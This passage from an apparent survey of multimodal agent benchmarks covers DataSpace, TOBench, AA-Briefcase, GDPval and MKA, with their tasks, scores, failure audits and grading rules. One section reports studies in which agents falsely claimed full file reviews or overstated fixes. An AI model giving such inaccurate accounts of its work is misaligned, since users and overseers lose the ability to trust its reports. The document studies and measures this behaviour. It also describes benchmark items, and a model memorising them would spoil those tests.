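|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 景华成长 (Jinghua Growth), equity | 1.000 | 1.250 | 1.045 | 1.128 | 12.8% | 8.5% | −16.4% |
| 海岳均衡 (Haiyue Balanced), balanced | 2.000 | 2.250 | 1.953 | 2.142 | 7.1% | 5.0% | −13.2% |
| Fund A, equity | 1.000 | 1.200 | 1.020 | 1.060 | 6.0% | 8.5% | −15.0% |
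| Fund B, balanced | 1.000 | 1.100 | 1.045 | 1.090 | 9.0% | 5.0% | −5.0% |

For Jinghua Growth, the agent calculates a return of 1.128 / 1.000 − 1 = 12.8% from the database. It looks up the fund's category and finds the equity benchmark of 8.5% in the PDF, which the fund beat. The maximum drawdown is 1.045 / 1.250 − 1 = −16.4%, which is beyond the cutoff from the video, so the fund belongs in the answer.

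Haiyue Balanced also passes both tests, since it returned 7.1% against its benchmark's 5.0% and its drawdown of −13.2% triggered the alert. Fund A triggered the alert but did worse than its benchmark, and Fund B beat its benchmark but didn't fall far enough to trigger the alert. The agent must also rank the funds that pass both tests by severity, and it puts Jinghua Growth first because its drawdown was larger.

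Small mistakes can change the whole table. If the agent stores the return as 0.128 but the benchmark as 8.5, no fund appears to beat its benchmark and the answer is empty. If it compares Jinghua Growth's peak with the lowest price in the table, 1.000, it calculates a fall of 20% that never happened, because the low came before the peak. The agent also has to know whether a peak from 2022 counts, which depends on the alert's definition in the video.

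### How DataSpace turns database questions into folders

DataSpace has 410 tasks and 7,439 files. The agent must answer each question with a complete table. Li and colleagues started from two existing collections of English questions, in which each question comes with a database and a working query that answers it. They took 363 tasks from BULL, which covers finance, and 47 from EHRSQL, which covers hospital records.

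They translated some questions and databases into Chinese, and in 265 tasks the agent has to work across both languages. They then sampled rows to give each task its own database and ran the query on it to get the correct answer. They saved the tables as CSV, JSON, SQLite (a database in a single file), Markdown or PDF files. For the Markdown and PDF files, a language model turned the rows of a table into a long report. The median folder has 20 files, and the median PDF has 22 pages.

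One report in Task 310 splits data from a table across separate passages. One passage connects laboratory event 142456 with a patient, a hospital admission and a time. Another gives the test code and the result, 151 units per litre, for the same event. Only the event number links the two passages, so the agent has to combine evidence even within one document.

For some tasks, Li and colleagues moved a condition out of the question and into a generated video. In Task 193, the agent has to search a SQLite database for share freezes that meet a "Major Share Freeze Alert". (A share freeze stops a shareholder from selling.) An early scene in the video shows the company's code, 600180, and a later one shows a settings panel with a cutoff of 5.00% of all shares.

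One shareholder, Shen Renrong, had 15 million shares frozen, which the database lists as 0.0598 of the total. A supply-chain company had 21 million frozen, but these were only 0.024 of the total. The first record passes the 5.00 percent threshold and the second fails, so an agent that judged by the number of shares would reverse these results. An agent that compared 0.0598 with 5.00 without converting the units would reject both records.

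Some tasks require a video but little combining of evidence. In Task 82, the agent has to say which of two transfers of a company's shares started from the higher ownership percentage, and the video shows everything it needs on screen.

At least two of 11 experts solved each task without seeing the reference answer, then checked that answer against their own. If they disagreed, the researchers repaired the task or removed it.

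### Lower scores on combined tasks

Li and colleagues tested six models in July 2026, all in the same simple harness. A task counts as correct only if the entire table matches. The best model, Grok 4.5, solved 272 of the 410 tasks, and 76 tasks were not solved by any model.

| Tasks correct, July 2026 | All (410) | One file format (276) | Several formats (134) | No join (297) | Join (113) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
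| Grok 4.5 | 66.3% | 68.8% | 61.2% | 69.0% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 65.2% | 63.4% | 67.7% | 56.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 53.4% | 58.0% | 44.0% | 57.6% | 42.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 39.3% | 43.8% | 29.9% | 42.8% | 30.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.9% | 37.3% | 23.9% | 38.4% | 18.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.5% | 32.6% | 20.1% | 31.6% | 20.4% |

Every model scored 1.8 to 14.0 percentage points lower on tasks that need several formats. On tasks that need a join, which matches records across tables, scores were 9.7 to 19.8 points lower than on the rest.

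Li and colleagues call these gaps descriptive rather than causal because the two groups contain different questions. Tasks that need several formats may also involve harder calculations or less familiar data. One task can need both a join and several formats, so the two gaps can't be added together.

The video results show how misleading such a comparison can be. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 73.2% of the tasks that need a video but only 62.0% of the others. Moving a condition into a video is unlikely to make a question easier, so those tasks were probably simpler to begin with. This may be partly because the researchers put answers into videos only when the question was simple and the result was short.

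The number of columns in the answer also seems to matter. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 15.2% of the tasks with a one-column answer and 49.3% of those with several columns, a larger gap than any in the table above. If join tasks more often have one-column answers, part of the model's 19.8-point gap could come from how it lays out its answers rather than from trouble with joins.

Chance could also explain some of the gaps between one format and several. With groups of this size, each gap has a margin of error of roughly nine to eleven points. The gaps exceed that margin for the four weaker models but not for Grok 4.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. All six gaps are in the same direction, but the models attempted the same questions, so this is weaker evidence than six independent tests would be.

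A fairer experiment would keep the question and data the same and change only the file type. Testers could give an agent the fund benchmarks as a CSV file in one run and as a PDF in another. DataSpace's construction method suits this well because every document starts as a table.

### What counts as several modalities

The overall score is a weaker measure of how well agents combine different kinds of evidence than the contents of the folders suggest. Every folder contains CSV files, but the solutions that the researchers checked use one in only 58 tasks. The video is needed for 97 of the 189 folders that contain one. Only 134 tasks, about a third, need more than one modality, and 19 of those need three.

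Even the figure of 134 is an overcount, because Li and colleagues treat each file format as a separate modality. A task that needs a CSV file and a SQLite database counts as multimodal, although both files contain tables. They also recorded only one sufficient solution for each task, so a "required" file is one that this solution uses, and an agent might solve the task without it.

### Are generated files too clean?

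DataSpace's documents and videos are arguably easier to use than real ones. The document generator has to state every value it receives and can't introduce a competing value for the same record. Each passage repeats an identifier so the agent can link it to others. The videos show their rules as readable text, and a few well-chosen still frames may be enough to recover those rules. Real folders contain crooked scans, half-finished notes and different names for the same project.

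The generated documents are also awkward in ways that real ones seldom are. For example, few hospitals would describe thousands of laboratory results in prose and put the patient's identity in a different passage from the result. So the benchmark may exaggerate some difficulties and leave out others.

In return, the researchers get answers they can check. They know what each table contained before they converted it, so they can run a query to find every row that belongs in the answer. The longest answer has 12,962 rows, which no expert could reliably compile from PDFs by hand. A program can compare the agent's table with the correct one, so no model is needed to judge it.

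This trade-off seems good for testing whether an agent can match records and apply exact rules, but it is poor for testing how an agent handles conflicts between sources, because the construction method largely removes them. In an audit of 136 failed tasks, only four failures came from badly reconciled conflicts, but few tasks gave agents the chance to fail this way.

### Comparing a manual with camera footage

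If a safety manual requires a certain glove for one step, an agent checking a factory video against the manual has to find that step in the footage, recognise the glove and compare it with the written description. The manual and the video share no number that a script could match instead.

*FieldWorkArena* (Takahashi, Moteki and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of work with recordings from a factory, a warehouse and shops. The footage is real, although actors play the staff and customers in the shops. The documents are less authentic, because the researchers edited the factory's manuals and adapted general ones for the warehouse, whose own manuals they couldn't publish. One use listed on Fujitsu's project page, *FieldWorkArena* (2025), is checking whether assembly workers follow operating procedures.

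In a simple task, the agent must determine whether anyone in a warehouse picture lacks protective equipment. It reads the safety manual to learn what equipment workers need, then looks for it in the picture. In a longer task, it must check each step of a glove procedure against the footage, record when the step starts and ends, and write a numbered report of every violation. The request for the longer task switches between "image" and "video clip", which may make the task harder.

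It is particularly hard to establish that a step is missing, because the researchers gave the models at most 30 still frames from each video and the step may have happened between two of them.

Of the 886 tasks, 54 are what the researchers call combination tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, with partial credit, the average scores on these were:

| Model | Combination tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
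| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.35 |

GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was the best model overall and scored 0.81 on extracting information from documents, but it came fourth on the combination tasks. There were only 54 of these tasks, so the order could easily be due to chance. All five scores may also be too high, because the automatic grader often accepted wrong answers.

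The scores are also an imperfect measure of how well agents combine files. Takahashi and colleagues define a combination task by the number of activities it involves, such as understanding a rule, examining a scene and reporting the result. In one published example, the request itself includes the rule that workers need a yellow or orange vest, so the agent doesn't have to find it in a manual. The researchers think the scores may be low because their simple agent did little to help the models break up long requests, rather than because of a limit of the models themselves. The models they tested are too old to show which explanation applies to agents of late 2026.

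### When sources disagree

Agents can't settle a conflict by counting how often each value appears. *CLASHarness*, a 2026 benchmark for agents that use computers, includes an expense claim whose correct amount, 725.46, doesn't appear in the text of the workspace, while an outdated amount, 850.00, appears 14 times. In another task, a manager urges the agent to grant someone access immediately because the approvals are complete. A picture of the permission table shows that two of the three approvals don't match the request, so an agent that searched only text would find nothing to contradict the manager.

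Choosing the newest source works better, but not always. *SMMBench* (2026) has questions in which newer evidence from one source replaces outdated evidence from another. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), which simulates the messages, emails and meeting notes of 30 projects, also includes questions about what was true at a particular time. If the question is which sales figure a team was using in March, a correction from April is the wrong answer, even though it's more accurate.

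When files conflict, sometimes the agent should report the conflict instead of choosing between them. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) modifies 11 due-diligence tasks, in which an agent reviews folders of documents and reports warning signs. It changes a recurring number in some folders but not others, creating 73 conflicts that the instructions don't mention. A successful report has to flag the discrepancy and say that someone needs to reconcile it, so an agent that used one of the numbers without mentioning the conflict would fail, even if it picked the original.

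These demands are sensible but different, and the request may not make clear which one applies. The person who has to sign the report will usually find a short note about the disagreement more useful than a silent choice. The note also lets them correct the agent if it chose badly.

AA-Briefcase puts such conflicts into longer projects. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), experts in fields such as data science and corporate strategy developed its 91 tasks, which are set in four simulated projects lasting several weeks each. Its nearly 2,000 source files often contradict each other. They include company documents, meeting transcripts, more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the files as a mix of real, altered and synthetic material, so they may be messier than DataSpace's.

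For every criterion, Artificial Analysis identified the smallest set of files an agent has to read. In June 2026, the stronger models passed about 55% of the criteria that needed only the instructions and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. The drop was larger for weaker models. As with DataSpace, this compares different questions, so the criteria that need five or more files may also be harder for other reasons.

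Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate at launch but met every criterion in only 3% of the tasks. The more capable models' most common failure was missing some of the requirements, including some hidden in the source files. This is partly a failure to apply a rule from one file to work based on others. The published results are broken down by number of files, type of file and kind of failure, but not by whether a criterion depends on a contradiction.

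The grader receives the agent's deliverable and the criterion but not the source files, so it can reward an agent for handling a contradiction only if the criterion covers it. An agent that found a real conflict the experts had missed would get no credit under the rubric.

Newer models have higher ratings on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, which sets GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort to 1,000 points. In early December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 1,811, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,796 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1,781. The uncertainty ranges of the first two overlap. The rating combines the rubric results with comparisons of analysis and presentation, so a model could rise by writing better reports without getting better at resolving contradictions.

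## Why do agents with the right evidence still hand in the wrong result?

An agent can have the correct result and still make a mistake when writing it out. This was the best model's most common failure in DataSpace. A careful check before submission could catch many of these mistakes, but agents often skip it, and even when they look at a mistake, they may not notice it.

### Where Grok 4.5 went wrong

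Li and colleagues looked for the cause of 136 of Grok 4.5's 138 failures in the July 2026 DataSpace test. For each one, GPT-5.6 Sol compared the agent's actions with a verified solution, identified the earliest error that the agent never corrected, and suggested what the agent should have done. A researcher then checked the evidence and confirmed or changed the result.

| Where the error began | Failed tasks | Typical errors |
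|---|---|---|
| Writing out the answer | 71 | Extra or missing columns (60), altered numbers or dates (9) |
| Understanding the request | 31 | Wrong idea of the output (17), wrong condition or period (13) |
| Interpreting the values | 12 | Wrong field, wrong unit, badly resolved conflict |
| Reading a file | 9 | Missed records, faulty parsing |
| Calculating | 5 | Wrong filter, join or grouping |
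| Finishing | 5 | Used up the allowed actions (4), didn't submit (1) |
| Choosing a source | 3 | Wrong file |

In the 60 tasks with extra or missing columns, the agent already had the result it needed. Suppose a question asks only for the names of funds that triggered an alert. The agent identifies the right funds, but its working table also lists each fund's drawdown, and it submits both columns. DataSpace's scoring program ignores column headings and column order but rejects a table with the wrong number of columns, so the agent gets no credit.

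If Grok 4.5 had submitted the right columns in those 60 tasks, it would have solved 332 of the 410, or 81% instead of 66%. Some of the rejected answers may still have been useful, since a manager who asked for names can ignore an extra column. A missing column may make the table useless, but the published counts don't separate missing columns from extra ones.

A writing error is also hard to tell from a misunderstanding. An agent that submits the drawdowns may have forgotten to remove them, or it may have thought the user wanted them. These cases can look the same because the audit used the agent's visible actions, not its hidden reasoning. The combined figure is more reliable. In 77 of the 136 failures (57%), the agent either misunderstood what the output should contain or submitted the wrong columns.

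Li and colleagues audited only Grok 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5 may have had a similar problem, since it did much worse when the answer had a single column.

### Why a wrong column count doesn't identify the cause

The scoring program sees only the table that the agent submits. In the fund question, the answer has six columns, including each fund's return and the benchmark for its category. If an agent leaves out the benchmark column, there are several possible reasons:

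- It had the benchmarks in its working table but dropped them when it saved the answer.
- It thought the user wanted it to compare the returns with the benchmarks but not to list them.
- It couldn't extract the benchmarks from the long PDF.

Rereading the request at the end could fix the first problem. It might not help with the second, because the agent could misread the request again. Rereading would not fix the PDF extraction.

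In the audit, 74 failed answers had the wrong number of columns. In 58 of them (78%), the error began when the agent wrote out the answer. In the other 16, it began with an earlier mistake.

Thirteen runs submitted nothing. Five of them simply failed to finish, but in the other eight, the agent had also made an earlier mistake and never corrected it. More time might not have helped those eight, because the agent could have continued from the same wrong assumption.

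Li and colleagues conclude that harnesses need to make sure the output has exactly the form the user requested. The choice of harness affects the score. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 model solved 46.3% of the tasks in the Grok Build harness and 31.0% in Smolagents. But without an audit of those runs, it isn't clear how much of the gap came from better-formed answers.

Late errors also occur outside tables. In MMTB, the largest group of failures for the Gemini 3.1 Pro agent occurred after it had the evidence it needed.

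### How an agent can check a finished file

An agent that checks a slide deck by rendering it has to render it again after each repair, because the repair may have caused a new problem. For example, moving a heading away from a logo might put it on top of a photograph.

A script can confirm that the deck has five slides and that the heading has the right words, but it may miss elements that overlap on a slide. The agent can see the overlap in a picture of the slide, but to find a sales figure taken from the wrong year, it has to check the figure against the source.

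### TOBench

Pi3AI's *TOBench*, a benchmark from May 2026, tests whether agents inspect and correct their work. It has 100 tasks, 67 in customer service and 33 in creative work. Agents can use 324 tools across 27 servers for jobs such as searching the web, recognising speech and editing slides or video. Some tools turn office files into pictures so the agent can check the layout.

A model plays the user and gives the whole request in one message. The agent also receives rules for the job, such as the font size for a heading or an instruction to review the finished layout.

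In Pi3AI's *TOBench*, a model proposed the tasks and people then audited them. The published code shows that the model first reads descriptions of the tools, then proposes situations in which they would be useful and writes easy, medium and hard tasks. This helps to ensure that agents have suitable tools, but the tasks may reflect what the tools can do more than what hotel managers or estate agents usually need.

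The next table shows how many tasks some of the models solved, calculated from the published percentages. Each task counts only as passed or failed.

| Tasks solved, May 2026 | Easy (39) | Medium (38) | Hard (23) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 26 | 13 | 2 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20 | 11 | 1 | 32 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 8 | 3 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 8 | 2 | 30 |
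| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 8 | 0 | 22 |

Qwen3.5-Plus leads mainly because of its results on the easy tasks. No model solved more than two of the 13 hard creative tasks. The researchers say that agents fail these because they make a plausible edit and stop without looking at the result. Their examples fit this explanation, but they didn't compare runs with and without a visual check, so they can't show how many more tasks one would solve. The hard tasks may also require better perception.

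The leaderboard lists human performance at 94.0%. Pi3AI doesn't say how many people did the tasks, what expertise they had, or whether they used the agents' tools or ordinary office software. The gap between 94% and 41% suggests that most of the tasks are feasible, but it isn't a careful comparison of agents and professionals.

The researchers sorted the failures into five categories:

| Category | Example |
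|---|---|
| Wrong choice of tool | Using a plain-text reader on a PDF |
| Wrong settings for a tool | Asking for a page beyond the end of a document |
| Weak perception or combination of evidence | Choosing the wrong moment in a video |
| Missing or inadequate checking | Confirming that a picture exists without looking at it |
| Problems outside the agent's decisions | An outage at an external service |

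Tool errors were the most widespread. Once an agent could use the tools properly, its failures were more often in perception or in combining evidence. Stronger models made fewer basic tool errors, so a larger share of their failures came from perception and the final check.

The researchers say they sorted the failures manually, but Pi3AI's published analysis scripts use Gemini 3 Pro to classify each failed run. People may have defined the categories that the model applied. Gemini 3 Pro also simulates the user, helps grade the work and is one of the models tested, so anything it consistently misses could affect several parts of the results.

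### A slide that the agent never viewed

In one TOBench task, a hotel manager wants a welcome slide for a boy who is turning ten and loves space. The agent must turn the boy's photograph into a picture of an astronaut, then put it on a slide with a title, a greeting and the hotel's logo. The rules require it to follow a template and check the finished layout.

The agent viewed the original photograph, the logo and the new astronaut picture, but never the slide. It added a new text box in almost the same place as the template's title box instead of filling that box in. It put the logo's top edge at 7.5, apparently in inches. A standard slide is 7.5 inches high, so the logo probably ended up below the bottom edge.

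The agent then extracted the slide's text. The output still contained the template's words "Welcome Title" and didn't include the new title. Despite this clear sign of an error, the agent wrote that the presentation looked good. It listed the folder to confirm the file existed, then ended the task. The finished slide had overlapping elements and formatting errors.

A rendered picture would have shown the overlap immediately, but even without better vision, the agent could have suspected a problem from the text it had extracted.

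### Frames that didn't match the speech

Another agent had to turn a 46-second screen recording into a written tutorial, with one still frame for preparing the data and another for the code. It transcribed the speech, extracted a frame every five seconds and viewed four of them. It then saved frames from seconds 2 and 22, looked at both and approved them. The researchers judged that it hadn't matched the transcript to the video and had chosen the wrong frames.

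Here the agent did check its work, but its reading of the frames was unreliable. It first said the opening frame showed files called data.csv and Untitled.ipynb, then a few steps later gave different names for the files in the same frame. The transcript in the published log has no timestamps, so the agent had to work out when the speaker said each sentence.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made a similar mistake with a clip of about 42 seconds in which a courier gives three reasons not to deliver food. It had to save the picture of the courier's working hours that appears during the first reason. Instead, it saved an outdoor scene from second 40, although the first reason comes near the beginning.

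Repeated checking doesn't help if the agent can't judge what it sees. Qwen3.5-Plus had to place two signatures on the right lines of a lease, and it adjusted them from turn 5 to turn 40. In the final image, the landlord's signature still covered a label, and the tenant's was far from its line.

Even a perfect check of the layout would miss some errors. Gemini 3 Pro counted 28 chairs in a sketch of a wedding venue that showed 27. It then made a tidy workbook with working formulas and a total that was $5 too high. It would have had to recount the chairs to catch the mistake.

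### What happened when GPT-5 had to look

The GDPval experiment by Patwardhan and colleagues tested whether better instructions could make an agent check its work more thoroughly. Formatting was a natural target because it was the main reason experts preferred human work to GPT-5's. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 most often lost to human work because they hadn't followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised files but didn't deliver them.

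Under the new instructions, GPT-5 had to convert every page or slide to an image and look for text that was cut off, overlapping or hard to read. It then had to run scripts to find blank pages and similar faults, match each part of the request to a part of the deliverable, and open every file before submitting it. It had to fix any formatting problem it found and then repeat all the steps.

GPT-5 then inspected its files in nearly every run, and the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs were gone. But almost two thirds of its PowerPoint files still had serious formatting errors. In most of those cases, the agent must have looked at the slides and either missed the problem or failed to fix it.

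Visual checks may have had little to do with the disappearance of the black squares. Such squares often appear where a font lacks a character, and the instructions also banned a special hyphen, emojis and unusual bullet points, which some fonts lack. The instructions also told the agent to use LibreOffice for every PDF because other software sometimes produced odd marks.

Checking the deliverable against the request might have prevented some of Grok 4.5's column errors in DataSpace. This check takes little effort and doesn't require vision, but an agent that had misunderstood the request could still approve the wrong table.

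### When agents report work they didn't do

A user may rely on an agent's final message to learn what it checked. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared such messages with records of what the agents had opened. They gave 12 models five review jobs, such as vetting a set of mathematical proofs or deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. The agent had to review all the files and explain how it had done so. The files for each job together fitted within every model's context window.

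The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything. In another 27.5%, it didn't mention the gap.

| Runs out of 100, 2026 | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
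|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents missed 58.2% of them in runs where they falsely claimed a full review, compared with 32.4% in runs where they had opened every file. They missed 76.8% when they admitted their review was incomplete, but then the user had a warning.

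The researchers then tested six Claude and GPT models, either requiring or prohibiting subagents, which are helper agents that each take part of the work. Agents that had to use subagents were more likely to open every file. But when their reviews were still incomplete, they hid or denied the gap in 83% to 100% of their reports, depending on the model. The main agent may not have exact information about what its helpers read, which would make accurate reporting harder.

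These percentages don't apply to ordinary work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce false claims. They developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus. The files contained text and code, not photographs or recordings. With mixed files, their measure would miss some of the material an agent skipped, because an agent that extracts the text of a PDF counts as having opened it even if it never looks at the charts.

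Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward a report that sounds complete more than one that admits a gap, but they didn't test this. OpenAI has given a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and trained later models to admit failure on impossible tasks. The three GPT-5.6 models in the study, which came out after that change, still hid or denied the gap in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

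False reports also occur in everyday programming. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%).

In a separate set of conversations, the agent admitted a problem after the user challenged its claim. Of the 339 claims the researchers could classify, 69.3% overstated the agent's success. For example, one agent said it had fixed a database that was missing some tables. It had changed the code, but the new routine skipped every command because each block began with a comment. The user found out only after restarting the server and seeing the same errors. On average, resolving a disputed claim took 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time.

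A second model can find many of these claims if it has the record of the agent's actions. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and records, with detailed guidance on what to check. It scored 93.1% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports. When they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it scored about 80%. Someone who receives only a finished workbook and a short message usually doesn't have the record.

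## How is a finished file graded, and can the grade be trusted?

An agent's score depends partly on the rule for combining separate checks and partly on the grader's accuracy. A file that meets 68 of 70 equally weighted requirements gets 97% under one benchmark's rule and zero under another's. MKA's automatic grader, the most carefully tested among these benchmarks, agreed with experts 96.2% of the time, though it was more likely to miss a fault than to fail correct work. MMTB and TOBench report no such test for sound and video.

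### Five scoring rules

DataSpace requires an exact match. If Y is the correct table and Y′ is the agent's, then

task score = 1 if some order of the columns makes Y′ equal to Y, and 0 otherwise.

The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. The grading program tries different column orders, at most 720 because the widest answer has six columns. It keeps each row together when it moves the columns, so an agent gets no credit for listing the right funds and returns but pairing them wrongly. Row order matters in 92 of the 410 tasks.

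Before comparing the tables, the program puts the values into a standard form. It trims spaces from text, rounds numbers to a precision that reviewers chose for each column, and converts times with a time zone to universal time. If the reviewers chose percentage points for a fund's return and allowed a percent sign, "12.8%" and "12.8" both match, but "0.128" doesn't, because the program doesn't rescale numbers without a percent sign. The comparison is also case-sensitive, so "equity" doesn't match "Equity".

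Li and colleagues chose to ignore column headings when grading, so that an agent can call a column "Fund" or "Fund name". As a result, an agent could swap the headings for the funds' returns and their benchmarks and still pass, even though a reader would think that every fund had done worse than its benchmark.

*MMTB* gives partial credit and also sets a pass mark. A separate program for each task gives the output a score s between 0 and 1, and each task has its own pass mark τ. With N tasks,

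share of tasks completed = (number of tasks where s ≥ τ) / N

average partial score = (sum of all s) / N.

A file can pass without being perfect. In one subtitle task, the Gemini 3.1 Pro agent and Codex both passed, with scores of 0.960 and 0.955. In another, the score falls linearly as the timing error grows, and subtitles that were 0.7 seconds off throughout scored 0.64. If perfect timing scores 1, each tenth of a second of error lowers the score by about 0.05.

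In TOBench, every check must pass. If e is 1 for a passed check and 0 for a failed one, and a task has m checks, then

task score = e₁ × e₂ × … × eₘ.

Pi3AI wrote a separate list of checks for each task, using a model to draft them and people to review them. Some checks concern the format, such as a file's name. In others, a vision model judges the layout or content. Still others use the record of the agent's tool calls, for example to confirm that it looked up a price instead of inventing one. The check scores are multiplied together, so one failed check makes the result zero. An agent can therefore hand in a good file and still fail because it skipped a required step. *MMTB*'s programs, by contrast, check only the files the agent leaves behind.

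Some TOBench checks also repeat a live search, such as one for the weather or a share price. The grader has to run soon after the agent finishes, or a correct answer may no longer match the new search result.

MKA uses a weighted share. If w is a criterion's weight, from 1 to 5, and s is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then

task score = (sum of w × s) / (sum of w).

Suppose a rubric has four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1. An agent that fails only the first gets (3 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 50%, while one that fails only the last gets 90%. If an agent runs out of time, its unfinished file still gets marks for what it contains, but an agent that produces nothing scores zero.

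The rubrics have between 20 and 150 criteria, but every task counts equally in the benchmark average. The climb score uses the same formula with fewer criteria. To select them, Singh and colleagues ran four earlier models three times on each task. They excluded a criterion only if all four models passed it in at least two of three runs, which left 7,888 of the 14,284 criteria.

The grader marks each criterion separately and the formula does not include the links between them, so an agent can earn marks for a correct conclusion that it reached from a wrong measurement.

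GDPval has no checklist in its main method. An expert in the relevant occupation gets the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranks the deliverables. If a model's files win W comparisons with human work, tie T and lose L, then

share of wins and ties = (W + T) / (W + T + L).

This measures how often a model's work is at least as good as a particular professional's. It doesn't show how many requirements either of them met.

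### How much the rule changes the score

Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of meeting each criterion, and its failures are independent. With 70 criteria, the chance that it meets all of them is

0.98⁷⁰ ≈ 0.24.

Its expected share of the criteria is still 98%. The same agent therefore scores about 24% if every check must pass and about 98% if the benchmark gives partial credit. The gap grows with the length of the rubric:

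| Number of criteria | Expected share met | Chance of meeting all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 67% |
| 70 | 98% | 24% |
| 150 | 98% | 5% |

As with the five stages of a task, the share of perfect files depends on whether failures tend to occur together. With 70 criteria, it could be anywhere from zero to 98%.

Singh and colleagues don't report how many files met every criterion, because one trivial fault or grading mistake would change the result for a whole task. They report that the grader wrongly failed 2.1% of the criteria that experts passed. If those mistakes were independent, a flawless file with 70 criteria would get a perfect mark only about 23% of the time (0.979⁷⁰).

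| Rule | Score for a file that meets 68 of 70 equal checks | Well suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (DataSpace) | 0 | Tables that go straight into other software |
| Every check must pass (TOBench) | 0 | Short lists of essential requirements |
| Pass mark (*MMTB*) | 0.97, which passes if the mark is 0.9 | Work with a natural tolerance, such as subtitle timing |
| Weighted share (MKA) | 97% | Measuring progress on long tasks |
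| Expert comparison (GDPval) | Depends on the other file | Qualities that are hard to list in advance |

A weighted share doesn't show whether anyone could use the file. The road-repair estimate that left out the potholes still got most of the marks. A pass mark comes closer to showing this, but somebody has to choose the mark, and lowering it slightly can turn many near misses into passes. Experts comparing two files can consider qualities that no rubric mentions, such as whether a report is pleasant to read. But a file can win just because the other one is worse, and the result alone doesn't show a developer what to fix.

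### Why the grader must look at a file and also open it up

MKA's grader is also an agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in the Stirrup harness, in a fresh sandbox without web access. It gets the request, the rubric, the deliverable and the tested agent's final message. It can run scripts and view images, and it must write down its reasoning for each criterion before giving a verdict.

A grader needs to both read a file's contents and look at a picture of it, because each method misses things the other can find. In TOBench's wedding task, the user asks for a budget with real Excel formulas so that they can update it later. The finished workbook shows a total of $220, and the cell contains the formula =SUM(D2:D4). A picture of the sheet would look the same if the agent had typed 220, so the grader has to read the cell's contents. But a script that reads those contents wouldn't detect a chart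 that covers half the table.

The MKA grader's instructions warn about several such gaps, some of which also affect agents when they read files:

| What the grader does | What it can miss | What it should do as well |
|---|---|---|
| Turns a spreadsheet into pages and looks at them | Formulas, and columns that run off the page | Read the formulas and export each sheet as a CSV file |
| Reads the stored results of formulas | Totals that no program has calculated yet | Read the formula or calculate the total |
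| Reads cell colours with a script | Colours that come from the workbook's theme | Look at the sheet |
| Reads the paragraphs of a Word file | Text in tables, headers and text boxes | Search those parts too, or look at the pages |

The missing totals show how a grader can fail correct work. If a script saved a formula without a result, the total may be blank in the grader's PDF, although anyone who opens the workbook in Excel will normally see it. The instructions therefore tell the grader not to treat a blank cell as a missing answer.

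Page limits cause a similar problem. A Word file doesn't store its page count, and LibreOffice sometimes needs slightly more pages than Word for the same text. The grader therefore passes a report that seems to be one page too long.

Most of these warnings are against failing correct work. The instructions contain much less about passing incorrect work, which turned out to be the more likely mistake.

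### How often MKA's grader agrees with experts

Singh and colleagues tested the automatic grader on 50 of the 200 tasks, with one deliverable for each. Three experts independently marked every deliverable without knowing which model had made it. They could see the input files and had to give a written reason for each verdict. The grader then marked each deliverable three times.

With three experts and three grading runs, each criterion gives nine pairs of verdicts to compare. If all three experts fail a criterion and the grader fails it twice but passes it once, six of the nine pairs agree, or 67%. The researchers averaged these percentages within each task, giving more weight to important criteria, and then averaged the results across tasks.

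| | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree with each other | 99.8% | 99.6% to 100% |
| Grader agrees with experts | 96.2% | 94.7% to 97.6% |
| Grader passes a criterion that most experts failed | 7.1% | 3.6% to 11.4% |
| Grader fails a criterion that most experts passed | 2.1% | 1.2% to 3.1% |

Some agreement would occur by chance. The experts and the grader both passed about 70% of the criteria by weight, so they would have agreed 57.6% of the time even if they had handed out their verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for this, is

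(96.2 − 57.6) / (100 − 57.6) ≈ 0.91,

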